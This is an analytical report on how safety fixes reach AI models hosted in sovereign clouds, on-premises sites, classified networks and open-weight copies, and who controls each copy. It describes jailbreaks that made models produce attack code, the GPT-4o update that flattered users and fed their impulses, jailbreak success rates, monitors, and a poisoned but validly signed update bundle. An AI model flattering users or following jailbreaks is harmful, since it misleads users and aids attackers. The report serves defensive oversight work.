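# Sovereign and Local AI Hosting and the Delivery of Safety Updates

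## What a safety update changes, and where AI models are hosted

Sovereign or local AI hosting means running an AI model on computers that a particular state, or a customer in that state, controls to some degree. The computers may be in a national data centre, in a cloud under local law, or in a building with no outside connection. Governments and some banks and hospitals ask for such hosting. The companies that train AI models keep changing them after release, partly to fix faults that could hurt people. Local hosting raises the questions of whether those fixes reach every copy, how late they arrive, and who decides this.

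Suppose a developer (the company that trained the model) learns that a certain way of phrasing requests, known as a jailbreak, gets the model to write working attack code. Copies of the model run in four places: the developer's worldwide service, a single London region that a bank insists on, a sovereign cloud run by a French partner company, and a defence ministry's closed network. Once the developer has a fix, it can install it in its own service that day. The fix in London may depend on which versions the cloud company offers there. The French partner may want to test the fix first, and someone has to physically carry it into the ministry.

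Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government put the model under export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company considered the flaw minor because weaker models could do the same things. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored access through its own services the next day and promised access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

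### The parts of a deployed service

A chatbot or coding assistant has several parts. Its core is a model whose weights, the numbers produced by training, determine how it behaves. The model also reads standing instructions before each conversation. Classifiers, which are smaller models, check requests or answers and block harmful ones. The operator monitors use for patterns of misuse, often afterwards, and sets account rules for who may use the service. A safety update is any change to these parts made to reduce harm, up to withdrawing the model.

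Some safety updates take effect much faster than others, as an episode at OpenAI illustrates. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulses. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

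This was an easy weight change because the old weights already existed, while new weights require more training. OpenAI trains the model on example answers, then scores the model's own answers and trains it to favour the higher-scoring ones. It then runs the model on test sets, has experts try it, carries out safety evaluations and trials it with a small number of users. The company had released five major GPT-4o updates in ChatGPT in about a year.

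Replacing a classifier is a bigger change than editing instructions but a smaller one than retraining the model. Anthropic's June repair took at most 18 days, the time from the government's order to the end of the controls, and that period also included talks with officials. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews how AI companies screen traffic, Anthropic's first "constitutional" classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A later design reduced that increase to roughly 1%.

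This overhead matters more in a small local installation than in a global service, because the local operator may have no spare chips. A site that can answer 1,000 requests a minute without screening would lose about a fifth of its capacity with the old classifier's 23.7% overhead, leaving it able to answer about 808 (1,000 divided by 1.237). With a 1% overhead, it could answer about 990.

The design that uses less compute first screens exchanges with a linear probe, a weighted sum computed from the model's internal activity, and passes suspicious ones to a fuller check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the Anthropic paper behind the design, compares probes with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The best probe resisted attacks almost as well as that classifier. But a probe needs access to the model's internal activity as it runs, so the operator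 must install it with the model, and a probe fitted to one set of weights will probably need refitting for the next.

Classifiers can depend on other models too. When the new Fable 5 classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A local site without the older model could only refuse. Updates can also loosen a filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 change to those safeguards cut the number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. A site that missed that update would have kept turning away harmless questions about lab results.

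Some changes fall between new instructions and a full set of new weights. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less useful for building competing models by altering prompts, by using "steering vectors" (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), or by training a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected to apply these changes to about 0.03% of traffic without telling users. A government that wants to know exactly what its copy does may find such changes harder to accept than a visible refusal.

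A developer can change its monitoring or account rules without a new model. If it keeps records, it can search them for a new pattern of misuse, and it can close an account at once. It can also suspend access for everyone, as Anthropic did in June to comply with an order about foreign nationals, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

### Kinds of hosting, by distance from the developer

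| Kind of hosting | Where the model processes a request | How a change gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Global service | Any of the provider's data centres | The provider installs it centrally |
| Multi-country zone | Any data centre in a named group of countries | The provider installs it across the zone |
| Single region | One data-centre region | The provider installs it, if it offers that version there |
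| Sovereign cloud | A cloud under a given state's law, often with local staff | The provider or a national partner installs it |
| On-premises, connected | The customer's own machines | The machines download it |
| Air-gapped | Machines with no link to outside networks | Somebody carries it in |
| Downloaded open weights | Wherever the holder of the copy chooses | The holder fetches a new version, or doesn't |

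Large cloud companies sell the first three side by side. Under all three, Microsoft keeps stored data in a chosen geography and varies only where it processes data: anywhere in the world, within a zone, or in one region. Microsoft's European zone covered nine countries as of May 2026. A newer version of Microsoft's documentation, quoted by the Japanese site TIMEWELL, adds an Asia Pacific zone. From Sydney, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can choose routing that stays among Australian regions or routing that may use any supported region in Asia Pacific, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

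Microsoft gives new models and features to global deployments first. *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by AWS architect Zaid Barkat, describes how location limited one customer's choice of models on AWS. The customer was a multinational whose compliance team insisted that the model process every request in London. In August 2026, this limited it to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while customers who could accept Ireland or Stockholm had Opus 4.8 and the newer Sonnet 5. AWS also offered a European option from London, but it could process requests in Frankfurt or Paris, which the customer had ruled out.

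The United Arab Emirates had a similar lag. When OpenAI began running ChatGPT on chips inside the country, customers who chose that option could use only GPT-5.2, although the GPT-5.6 family already existed, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. The earliest version of OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* gives the same limit. A later version lists GPT-5.5 and one member of the GPT-5.6 family, and the latest version lists the whole family.

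In both cases, a provider offered different model versions in different places at the same time. When this happens, one worldwide fix becomes several. But both cases concern whole new models, so they don't show that a new classifier arrives late for a model already running in London or Abu Dhabi. An older model also isn't necessarily more dangerous.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), sorts the "sovereign cloud" products of Microsoft, Google and AWS into three tiers. In the first, the US company still runs the cloud but adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds. In the second, a national company runs the cloud. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's technology in France, and Bleu, a French joint venture, runs Microsoft's. The third tier consists of disconnected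 clouds, mostly for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud does not fit neatly into these tiers because AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, but only staff who live in the EU operate it, separately from the rest of AWS.

On-premises systems can be connected or disconnected. Microsoft's Azure Local, a cloud platform for the customer's own servers, can be managed through Microsoft's cloud or run without ever connecting to it. Virtualization Review's *Sovereign Cloud* describes how administrators update the disconnected version by downloading updates on another machine and transferring them. Meinhardt and colleagues mention doubts about how isolated some "air-gapped" clouds really are.

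An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The developer can publish a better version but cannot retrieve the old one or make anyone install the new one.

### Why states and firms want it

Fear of being cut off is a large part of why governments want sovereign hosting. US companies provide about 75% of the world's cloud services, according to Whyman's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, a December 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Whyman traces much of Europe's alarm to May 2025, when a Microsoft email account was suspended after the US government sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Governments also worry about Chinese hacking and US legal access to data abroad, according to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, which allows that some of the fears may be overblown.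 The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 gave governments stronger evidence of the risk, because an order from Washington took a leading model away from every foreign customer for more than two weeks.

Firms tend to have a narrower concern, which is where their data is kept. Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said in ITPro's *The hidden cost of sovereign AI* that clients "have mostly data residency concerns". Processing data locally can help firms satisfy an auditor or a regulator, and it may reduce delay.

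As of June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had counted 25 countries where the chip company Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its ready-made AI data centres. They also found 18 national initiatives under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments, but six of these concern only education, so the total overstates local hosting. The consultancy Gartner, cited by ITPro, forecasts that the share of countries tied to region-specific AI platforms will rise from 5% in 2026 to 35% by 2027.

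### Residency, localization and sovereignty

Sellers and buyers often use these terms interchangeably. Data residency is a promise or requirement that data stay in a named place, and it may cover only storage. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two independent settings, one for where the model runs and one for where data is stored. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but processing on local chips in only three, and even there some work, such as routing requests and checking logins, may happen elsewhere.

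Data localization laws require certain data to stay in the country. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that a foreign company may still access and manage that data. Sovereignty, as the paper uses the term, requires control over the technology as well as legal authority over the data.

A country can have local hosting without control, or the reverse. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine dropped its localization rules and moved ten petabytes of data from government bodies, universities and companies to clouds abroad. Whyman treats this, along with Estonia's backup "data embassy" in Luxembourg, as the opposite of localization, since the data leave the country but the state keeps legal control. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes the other case, a data centre on home soil that runs on American chips and models.

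### Data going out, changes coming in

For safety updates, whether data is entering or leaving a deployment matters more than any of these labels. Prompts, answers, logs and incident reports leave a local deployment, while new weights, classifiers and instructions enter it. Localization laws and residency promises mostly restrict what leaves, so they affect a developer's ability to spot misuse and share the details of an incident. A law that keeps data in a country does not by itself stop new weights from entering, because the developer can send them without taking any customer records out.

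Something other than data law usually slows incoming updates. A regulator or national partner may have to approve the new version, the network may be closed, the region may lack the chips to run the new version, or the customer may prefer the version it has already tested. The bank in London and the ministry with the closed network can both end up with an old model, but a change in data law would help neither if the bank's policy and the ministry's isolation remained.

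The two directions affect each other, because a developer cannot repair a flaw it doesn't know about. Amazon's researchers reported the Fable 5 flaw, so Anthropic did not need any foreign customer's records to build its classifier. If a jailbreak first appears inside a closed network, the developer learns of it only if someone there reports it.

A state that takes sovereignty seriously may also distrust the updates themselves. Singh and Sengupta warn that continuous updates can bring foreign dependencies into a model that began as a national one, and can change its behaviour. The GPT-4o episode supports this worry somewhat, because the update itself was faulty. An operator that waited a week before accepting any new version would have skipped it. In June 2026, the same rule would have delayed the Fable 5 classifier by a week.

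## Finding out who can change, watch or switch off each copy

A developer with a fix to send needs a list of the copies that lack it. For each copy, the list should show who can replace the weights, who can replace the classifiers, who can see the requests and answers, and who can stop the service. Customers and regulators need the same list to know whom to call when something goes wrong and who could change the model without asking them.

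Such lists get long quickly. Suppose a company has three versions of a model in four places, with a live copy and a test copy of each. That makes 24 copies and, with four answers for each, 96 answers. If a reseller runs three of those copies and never replies to questions, the company can confirm a fix on only 21 of the 24, so it shouldn't announce that the fix is in place everywhere.

An answer should name whoever can act with the access and staff they already have. A contract can give a company the right to object to a use without giving it any way to see or prevent that use. For example, Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage terms for the US Department of War (the defence department's current name) and cannot directly see how the Department uses its model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary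 Judgment* (2026).

Two bodies can also share a power. For example, a national partner may be able to block a new version that only the developer can make, so it helps to record both who can make a change and who can block it.

The answers in the table below come from the companies' documents and court records. "Unclear" means the company's published description leaves the question open.

| Kind of hosting | Replace the weights | Replace the classifiers | See requests and answers | Stop the service |
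|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud region or sovereign cloud | Cloud company or national partner, with versions from the developer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Cloud company or national partner |
| US classified networks, Claude | The Department or its contractor, after government tests, with versions from Anthropic | Not Anthropic; otherwise unclear | Not Anthropic | The Department; not Anthropic |
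| US classified cloud, OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI's classifiers; staff access unclear | OpenAI can end the contract; technical means unclear |
| Google-managed machines at the customer's site | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft's disconnected product | Customer, with Microsoft's support | Unclear | Customer | Customer |
| Downloaded open weights | Holder of the copy | Holder of the copy | Holder of the copy | Holder of the copy |

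The cloud row is vague because contracts differ. A bank in London may have a contract with a cloud company but none with the developer, and would then have to ask the cloud company all four questions.

### Claude on US classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, versions of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. Much of the public evidence about who controls these copies comes from litigation. In March 2026, after a dispute over permitted military uses, the Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts and had to explain what it could and couldn't do to a model the military was using.

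Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington on April 22, describes the deployed model as "static". According to the brief, once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot alter it, see how it is used, shut it down, or access any classifiers, probes or other monitoring systems that run alongside it.

Anthropic limits its claim to "existing arrangements", so the answers could differ under another contract. It also denies being able to push "undisclosed or unsanctioned" changes, which doesn't rule out changes that the Department knows about and approves. Anthropic engineers with security clearance may work on a deployed model if the Department lets them in and supervises them.

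Anthropic was a party to the case, and its account relies heavily on a declaration by its own head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The account faced opposition, but the judge in the parallel California case found that the government had not rebutted the evidence about access. She also noted that government lawyers had themselves relied on Ramasamy's description of the Department's testing. The account is therefore better evidence than a company's marketing, though it is no substitute for an outside engineer's inspection of the system.

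The order and the brief together show how a new version gets in:

1. Anthropic trains a new model. It cannot patch the old one as a software company would patch a program, so the new model replaces the old one completely.
2. It hands the model to the Department or to a main defence contractor.
3. The cloud companies and the Department run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people.
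4. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests, but it neither runs nor supervises the tests.
5. The government decides whether to approve the model for operational use.

So the government must approve every new version. Neither document gives the approval time, which a developer planning a fix would most want to know. The swap itself seems to be the easy part. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

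Who can deliver a fix also depends on the type of fix. In June, Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by adding a classifier, without replacing the model. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Somebody on the government's side would therefore have to install and run a new blocking classifier. Otherwise the repair would have to wait for a new model, or for a change to the model's instructions if the Department can make one.

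One argument for this arrangement is safety. A remote update cannot suddenly make the model worse, and independent tests give the Department a chance to catch a bad update before anyone depends on it. Such tests would have caught the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users only if they had checked for flattery.

The government's concern changed during the litigation. On March 17, Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. In later filings, the government's lawyers said that live access was not the Department's "true concern". According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the government's side raised the possibility at the appeal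 hearing in May that the software contained hidden "red line" restrictions. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

The two courts gave different weight to this risk. In August the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. The judge pointed out that the government had not discussed in its record why testing before deployment would miss hidden faults, and that many defence suppliers could add unwanted functions to an update.

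The appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one on September 25, under a different and broader statute. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

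The majority was concerned with the next version of the model, so it did not need to find that Anthropic could reach a running copy. The four questions do not yet cover that concern. "Who can replace the weights?" has two answers, because the Department decides whether to install new weights and Anthropic decides what they contain. The Department can test a new version and reject it, but testers can only find behaviour that they think to look for. If the Department rejected every new version, it would keep whatever flaws the old model has. An inventory should therefore record who makes the next version, who tests it and who can reject it.

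### OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, and described it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company provides its models only through a cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", machines in the field where someone might use the models to control autonomous weapons. OpenAI runs the safety system around the models, keeps "full discretion" over it, and runs and updates the classifiers. Engineers with security clearance work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

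OpenAI claims the power over classifiers that Anthropic told the court it lacked. If a new jailbreak appeared, OpenAI could in principle write a filter and install it without waiting for a new model.

The other three powers are harder to determine. A classifier has to receive a request to check it, so OpenAI's system must process the traffic. OpenAI also expects to "independently verify" that the Department respects its limits, which would require some view of the results. But it doesn't say whether its staff can read the requests or whether any records leave the classified network.

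OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. That legal right does not establish whether OpenAI could immediately turn the models off itself or would have to ask the Department to do it.

OpenAI does not state who approves a new version of the model or whether a classifier update must pass government tests before it takes effect. The contract passage it quotes refers to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which is too general to answer either question. If each classifier update needs a security review, OpenAI's advantage in speed could be small.

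The agreement also doesn't cover the whole Department. In an update on March 2, OpenAI added that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new contract to use its services. An inventory with a single line for "Department of War" could therefore be wrong about any copy that such an agency later obtains.

Anthropic had reason to say it had little control, because it was answering an accusation that it might sabotage military systems. OpenAI had reason to say it had a lot, because it was publicly defending a new contract that it claimed had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published, but he runs a competitor. If a regulator had only these two companies'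 accounts, I would be cautious about both, and more cautious about OpenAI's, since it appears on a company web page where no opposing lawyer could question it.

The Department seems to have let OpenAI have a power that it was afraid to let Anthropic have. By OpenAI's description, it can change the filters on a live classified service. The California judge found that the only factor the government had identified as unique to Anthropic was "trust", and a buyer's trust in a supplier can change much faster than the buyer can change its computers. A customer that accepts supplier-run classifiers gets quicker repairs but has to rely on the supplier's judgement about what to block.

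### Products for the customer's own building

Google and Microsoft both sell ways to run large models at a customer's site, but the two products divide control differently.

Google offers its Gemini models on "dedicated Google-managed hardware" connected to the customer's local network, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. Google manages these machines even though they are in the customer's building. The documentation's front page doesn't include a schedule for new versions or information on whether a customer can refuse one. It does list commands that show which models are available, so a customer can at least check the version column of its inventory.

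The same page points to training on protecting both weights and prompts while the machine is using them. One technique is remote attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic proof of the software it is running. A supplier can require this proof before it releases the key that unlocks the weights. If it does, the customer has the weights on its premises but cannot copy or alter them. The supplier may also be able to stop the model from starting by withholding the key, so a customer should ask who holds the keys and what happens after a restart.

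Google also sells an air-gapped version of Distributed Cloud. Because this version has no outside link, Google cannot install a new classifier remotely. The inventory therefore needs extra entries for who carries updates in, who checks them on arrival and when the last delivery took place.

Microsoft's product gives the customer more control. Phillips, in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, describes Foundry Local, which works with Azure Local and lets "qualified customers" run large models on their own hardware with no connection to Microsoft. The control plane, the software that starts, stops and configures everything else, runs in Microsoft's cloud in the connected version and on a machine at the customer's site in the disconnected version. Who can stop the service can therefore depend on the version, and a site that connects only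 some of the time may need an answer for each.

Phillips promises "comprehensive support for deployments, updates and operational health" while customers keep complete control of their data and hardware. He does not explain how a new model reaches a disconnected site or how soon after its release, and he does not mention safety classifiers. Administrators may well carry models in by hand, as they do Azure Local's platform updates, but those platform updates may not include a new filter for the model.

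Even a disconnected installation depends on outside companies. Foundry Local uses chips from suppliers such as Nvidia and needs the chipmaker's driver software, as well as security patches from the operating system's maker. Microsoft promises to support the email and document servers in its disconnected office package until at least 2035, but repairs are not guaranteed after that. If a product checks its licence with the supplier's server, the supplier can stop the product by no longer responding to those checks. A missing patch makes a site gradually less safe, while an expired licence or certificate could stop it in a day.

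A customer can find some of its copy's outside dependencies by disconnecting a test copy from every outside network, restarting it, moving its clock forward a year and seeing what fails. This should expose most licence checks and expiring keys before an emergency, though it won't reveal a future need for new drivers.

### Open weights

An agency that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on isolated machines holds all four powers itself. Because the model runs without contacting the developer, the developer cannot see the requests, replace the model file or stop the machine, and may not know that the copy exists. A licence may forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to discover a breach and then go to court.

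Such copies are also harder for outsiders to detect. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews to study how investigators might detect AI systems operating outside human control. It found that the traces visible from outside shrink as a system moves from cloud hosting to a mixture of cloud and local machines, and then to fully local hosting. One of its most promising methods is to monitor network traffic to the few companies that run the leading models, but a model on an isolated machine sends no such traffic.

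The holder can also train the weights further. An agency might do this to teach a model its own language or technical vocabulary, or to make it refuse fewer requests. The retrained model may keep the original's name but behave differently, and a fix made for the original, such as a linear probe, may not work on it. The inventory should therefore list the original model, the exact file, and every later change to the model's training or filters. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, lets the agency check that two sites have the same weights.

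Full control can make an open-weight copy safer than a hosted one. Its holder can add a strict classifier for its own risks, keep a version that has passed its tests, and repair a fault that the developer considers too minor to fix. But the holder needs people who can do this work. An agency with the weights but no AI engineers is free to replace a classifier but lacks the expertise to do it.

### Signs of a bad inventory

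A list that gives only "Claude" or "Gemini", without the exact version, is already inadequate. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the agency suspected malice or carelessness. An inventory that recorded both the version and the work it was for could have revealed the mismatch before staff ran into refusals.

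Pinned versions are another common problem. Customers pin an application to one version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. This is often sensible, particularly in a hospital or a bank that has tested that version. But a pinned copy isn't updated when a safer version comes out, so each one needs a named owner, a reason and a review date. If a large organisation's list shows every copy on the newest version, whoever compiled it probably copied the supplier's release notes without checking the machines.

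Copies are also harder to find when they come through resellers and contractors, because the end customer may see only a product with an AI feature. US defence contractors supply products that contain Claude or that they built with its help. When the president ordered agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology, State Department staff received instructions to "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. On March 2, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no complete list of what depended on the model.

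The law required the Department to consider less intrusive measures than a general exclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court majority accepted that the Department could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. A reliable inventory would have made that examination cheaper, though the Department might still have chosen a general exclusion.

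A list can also have the right names but the wrong locations. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks to keep staff from reaching Anthropic's tools. A firewall can block access to a service outside the network, but not to a copy that already runs inside it.

Forgotten test systems are the hardest to find. A team sets up a model for a trial, the project ends, and the machine keeps running with old weights and no filter. Nobody complains about it because nobody uses it. Some of the traces that Bollinger and colleagues propose for other purposes would help find these systems. They rate searching procurement records and public code repositories, where programmers sometimes leave access keys by mistake, as highly feasible. They rate searching outgoing traffic to AI providers as moderately feasible. These methods work best for copies that have contact with the outside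 world. On the ministry's closed network, someone with clearance has to look for the weight files and record which versions are there.

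## Delivering a safety fix to every deployment

Once a developer knows which copies lack a fix, the fix has to be built, tested, signed, approved, delivered to each site, installed and checked, and the old version has to be kept from returning. A company that updates its own service controls all of these steps and can skip outside approval and delivery. Local hosting divides the work among several organisations, and each handover can add a delay.

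Developers should record whether approval, transport, a chip shortage or a pinned version delayed the fix at each deployment, because faster approval won't help a site with no spare chips.

### Building the fix and testing it everywhere

The inventory largely determines what the developer should build. A new filter is often the quickest repair, but it doesn't help at a site where nobody can install one. The developer may have to make the same repair as a filter for its own service, as new instructions for a cloud partner, and as new weights for a closed network.

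Each form then needs testing on every model version in service and in every language users write in. Three versions and five languages make 15 combinations. If a bank in London keeps an older version that everybody else has abandoned, the total rises to 20, and five of those tests serve only that bank. Testing in each language matters because a filter that stops an attack in English may miss it in Thai or block harmless questions in Norwegian. A national partner with native speakers on staff could find such faults sooner than the developer.

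A model's original developer may have no part in testing versions that others have adapted. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, compared models from national companies and institutes with models from large US developers. To test safety, they wrote ten harmful requests, such as how to make fake IDs that are hard to detect. They put each request into each of 75 jailbreak templates from the tool GPTFuzzer, which gave 750 attacks per model.

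| Model | Maintainer | Successful attacks out of 750 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta (US) | 109 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta (US) | 117 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba (China) | 242 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX (Thailand) | 255 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG (South Korea) | 274 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral (France) | 426 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-70B | Alibaba (China) | 461 | 61.5% |
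| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 531 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral (France) | 552 | 73.6% |

The Thai and Nordic models offer the most useful comparison because both started from Llama3-8B. Attacks succeeded about 2.2 times as often on the Thai model and about 4.5 times as often on the Nordic model as on Meta's own version. When the researchers made the ten harmful requests without a jailbreak, the Nordic model answered five and Llama3-8B answered none.

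The study tested only two adapted models, using one attack tool and ten requests, which it lists in English. The models are also several generations old. The results can't show whether further training weakened Meta's safeguards or whether the national teams never added enough of their own. The researchers also didn't measure how quickly any maintainer repairs a known flaw. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that an adapted model keeps the original's protections. If Meta repaired Llama 3, the Thai model would stay the same until SCBX repaired and tested it separately.

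### Small fixes that travel easily

Because a full set of model weights is large, developers have looked for smaller fixes to send. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4.71-megabyte "policy patch" for a 7-billion-parameter model that takes up about 13 gigabytes.

A language model first converts each piece of a prompt into a list of numbers. The patch puts 50 more lists in front of every prompt. They don't correspond to real words, but they push the model towards safer answers, much as a written instruction would. The patch doesn't change the model's weights, so the operator can remove it if it causes trouble.

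The researchers make a patch using only the answers of a second, safer model. They train the 50 lists in two stages. The patched model first learns to imitate the safer model's answers, then learns to prefer them to the unpatched model's answers. Training the patch took about 1.7 hours of GPU time, compared with roughly 96 for the safer model.

The researchers tested patches on three problems:

- For toxic language, they used prompts chosen to provoke it and generated 25 answers to each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic answer fell from 99.2% to 12.5% for Llama-2-7B, but only from 98.3% to 45.8% for Llama-3-8B. A short written instruction to be safe left the rates at 83.1% and 89.1%.
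- For gender bias, the share of Llama-2-7B's sentences that contained gendered words fell from 29% to 1%.
- For harmful requests, they put 320 requests to each of three models. Before patching, the models gave unsafe answers to between 68% and 70% of them, and afterwards to none.

The last result is probably less impressive than it looks. The researchers had first trained those three models to be too compliant, so the patches started from a deliberately weak baseline. The patched models and the safer ones also scored identically, to four decimal places, on text fluency, which suggests that both were giving much the same stock refusal. The paper reports general-knowledge scores only for the toxicity patch, so a hospital that installed a refusal patch would need to check for itself that the model still answered ordinary medical questions.

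Patches also combine badly. When the researchers averaged a toxicity patch with a bias patch, every test prompt produced at least one toxic answer, the same result as with no patch. Training a single patch on toxicity and then on bias, with old examples mixed in, worked better, but the toxic rate was 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity patch alone in the same experiment. A site that adds fixes one at a time could therefore undo earlier ones. It would be safer for the developer to send one cumulative patch and retest it against every flaw it is meant to cover.

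Arif and colleagues present patches as a stopgap between major releases and leave open how well they withstand stronger attacks. Their models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The method also requires an operator who can insert numbers directly into the model's input, which an ordinary cloud customer can't do.

How much the patch's small size helps depends on the connection. Over a link of one megabit per second, perhaps to a ship, the full model would take about 29 hours to arrive and the patch about 38 seconds. If a ministry receives updates by courier, both take the same time to arrive. The patch is also preferable where hardware is scarce, because it slowed the model by 2.5%, while a LoRA adapter, a popular kind of small add-on to the weights, slowed it by 24% and reduced toxicity only slightly more.

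### Signing the fix

Unlike a fix for the developer's own service, which never leaves the developer's systems, a fix for a closed network may pass through a cloud company, a contractor and a courier, any of whom could alter or replace it. The developer therefore signs the file digitally so that the site can check that it came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since.

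Checking only an update's signature and the file's fingerprint misses many bad updates. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) reports a test on a small model running without network access on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The updates were signed bundles of documents for the model to consult, which is a simpler case than new weights, though the same checks apply to any signed file. With only these checks, the device accepted six of nine bad updates, including an out-of-date bundle, an expired one, and one signed with a key that the publisher had already cancelled.

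A stricter checker rejected all nine. It also checked the version number, the expiry date, the status of the key and whether the update suited the installed software, and it took about 4.5 milliseconds, almost the same as the simple check. The harder part is writing such a checker correctly. The researchers' first version accepted an update signed with the cancelled key if the accompanying file named the current key, and they found the mistake only on review.

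Neither checker could detect a harmful update that the publisher had properly signed. The researchers added false passages to a bundle, signed it and installed it. The model had answered 30 test questions correctly before the update. Afterward it got none of them right and gave the planted answer to 14. A site that trusts the developer's key still has to rely on the developer's testing or do some of its own.

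### Getting approval

Approval rules differ in whether they block a fix, delay it, or allow it with notice. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has recently shifted substantially towards requiring only notice.

Under FedRAMP's older process, a cloud company had to ask permission before making a significant change to a service with a government customer. In February 2026, FedRAMP began offering a notification process instead. *Delivering Significant Change* (FedRAMP, 2026) describes the old requirement as one of the largest incentives for companies to create separate government versions of their services. The approval rule therefore increased the number of copies that needed a fix, as well as slowing the fix for each one.

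The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), date from June 24. They sort changes by how much they disturb the service:

1. Routine recurring changes need no notice. Examples include ordinary patches and updates to the lists that security software uses to recognise threats.
2. Adaptive changes need notice within 10 business days after the company finishes them. One listed example is adding models to an AI service that already has approval, provided that customer data doesn't go to new services.
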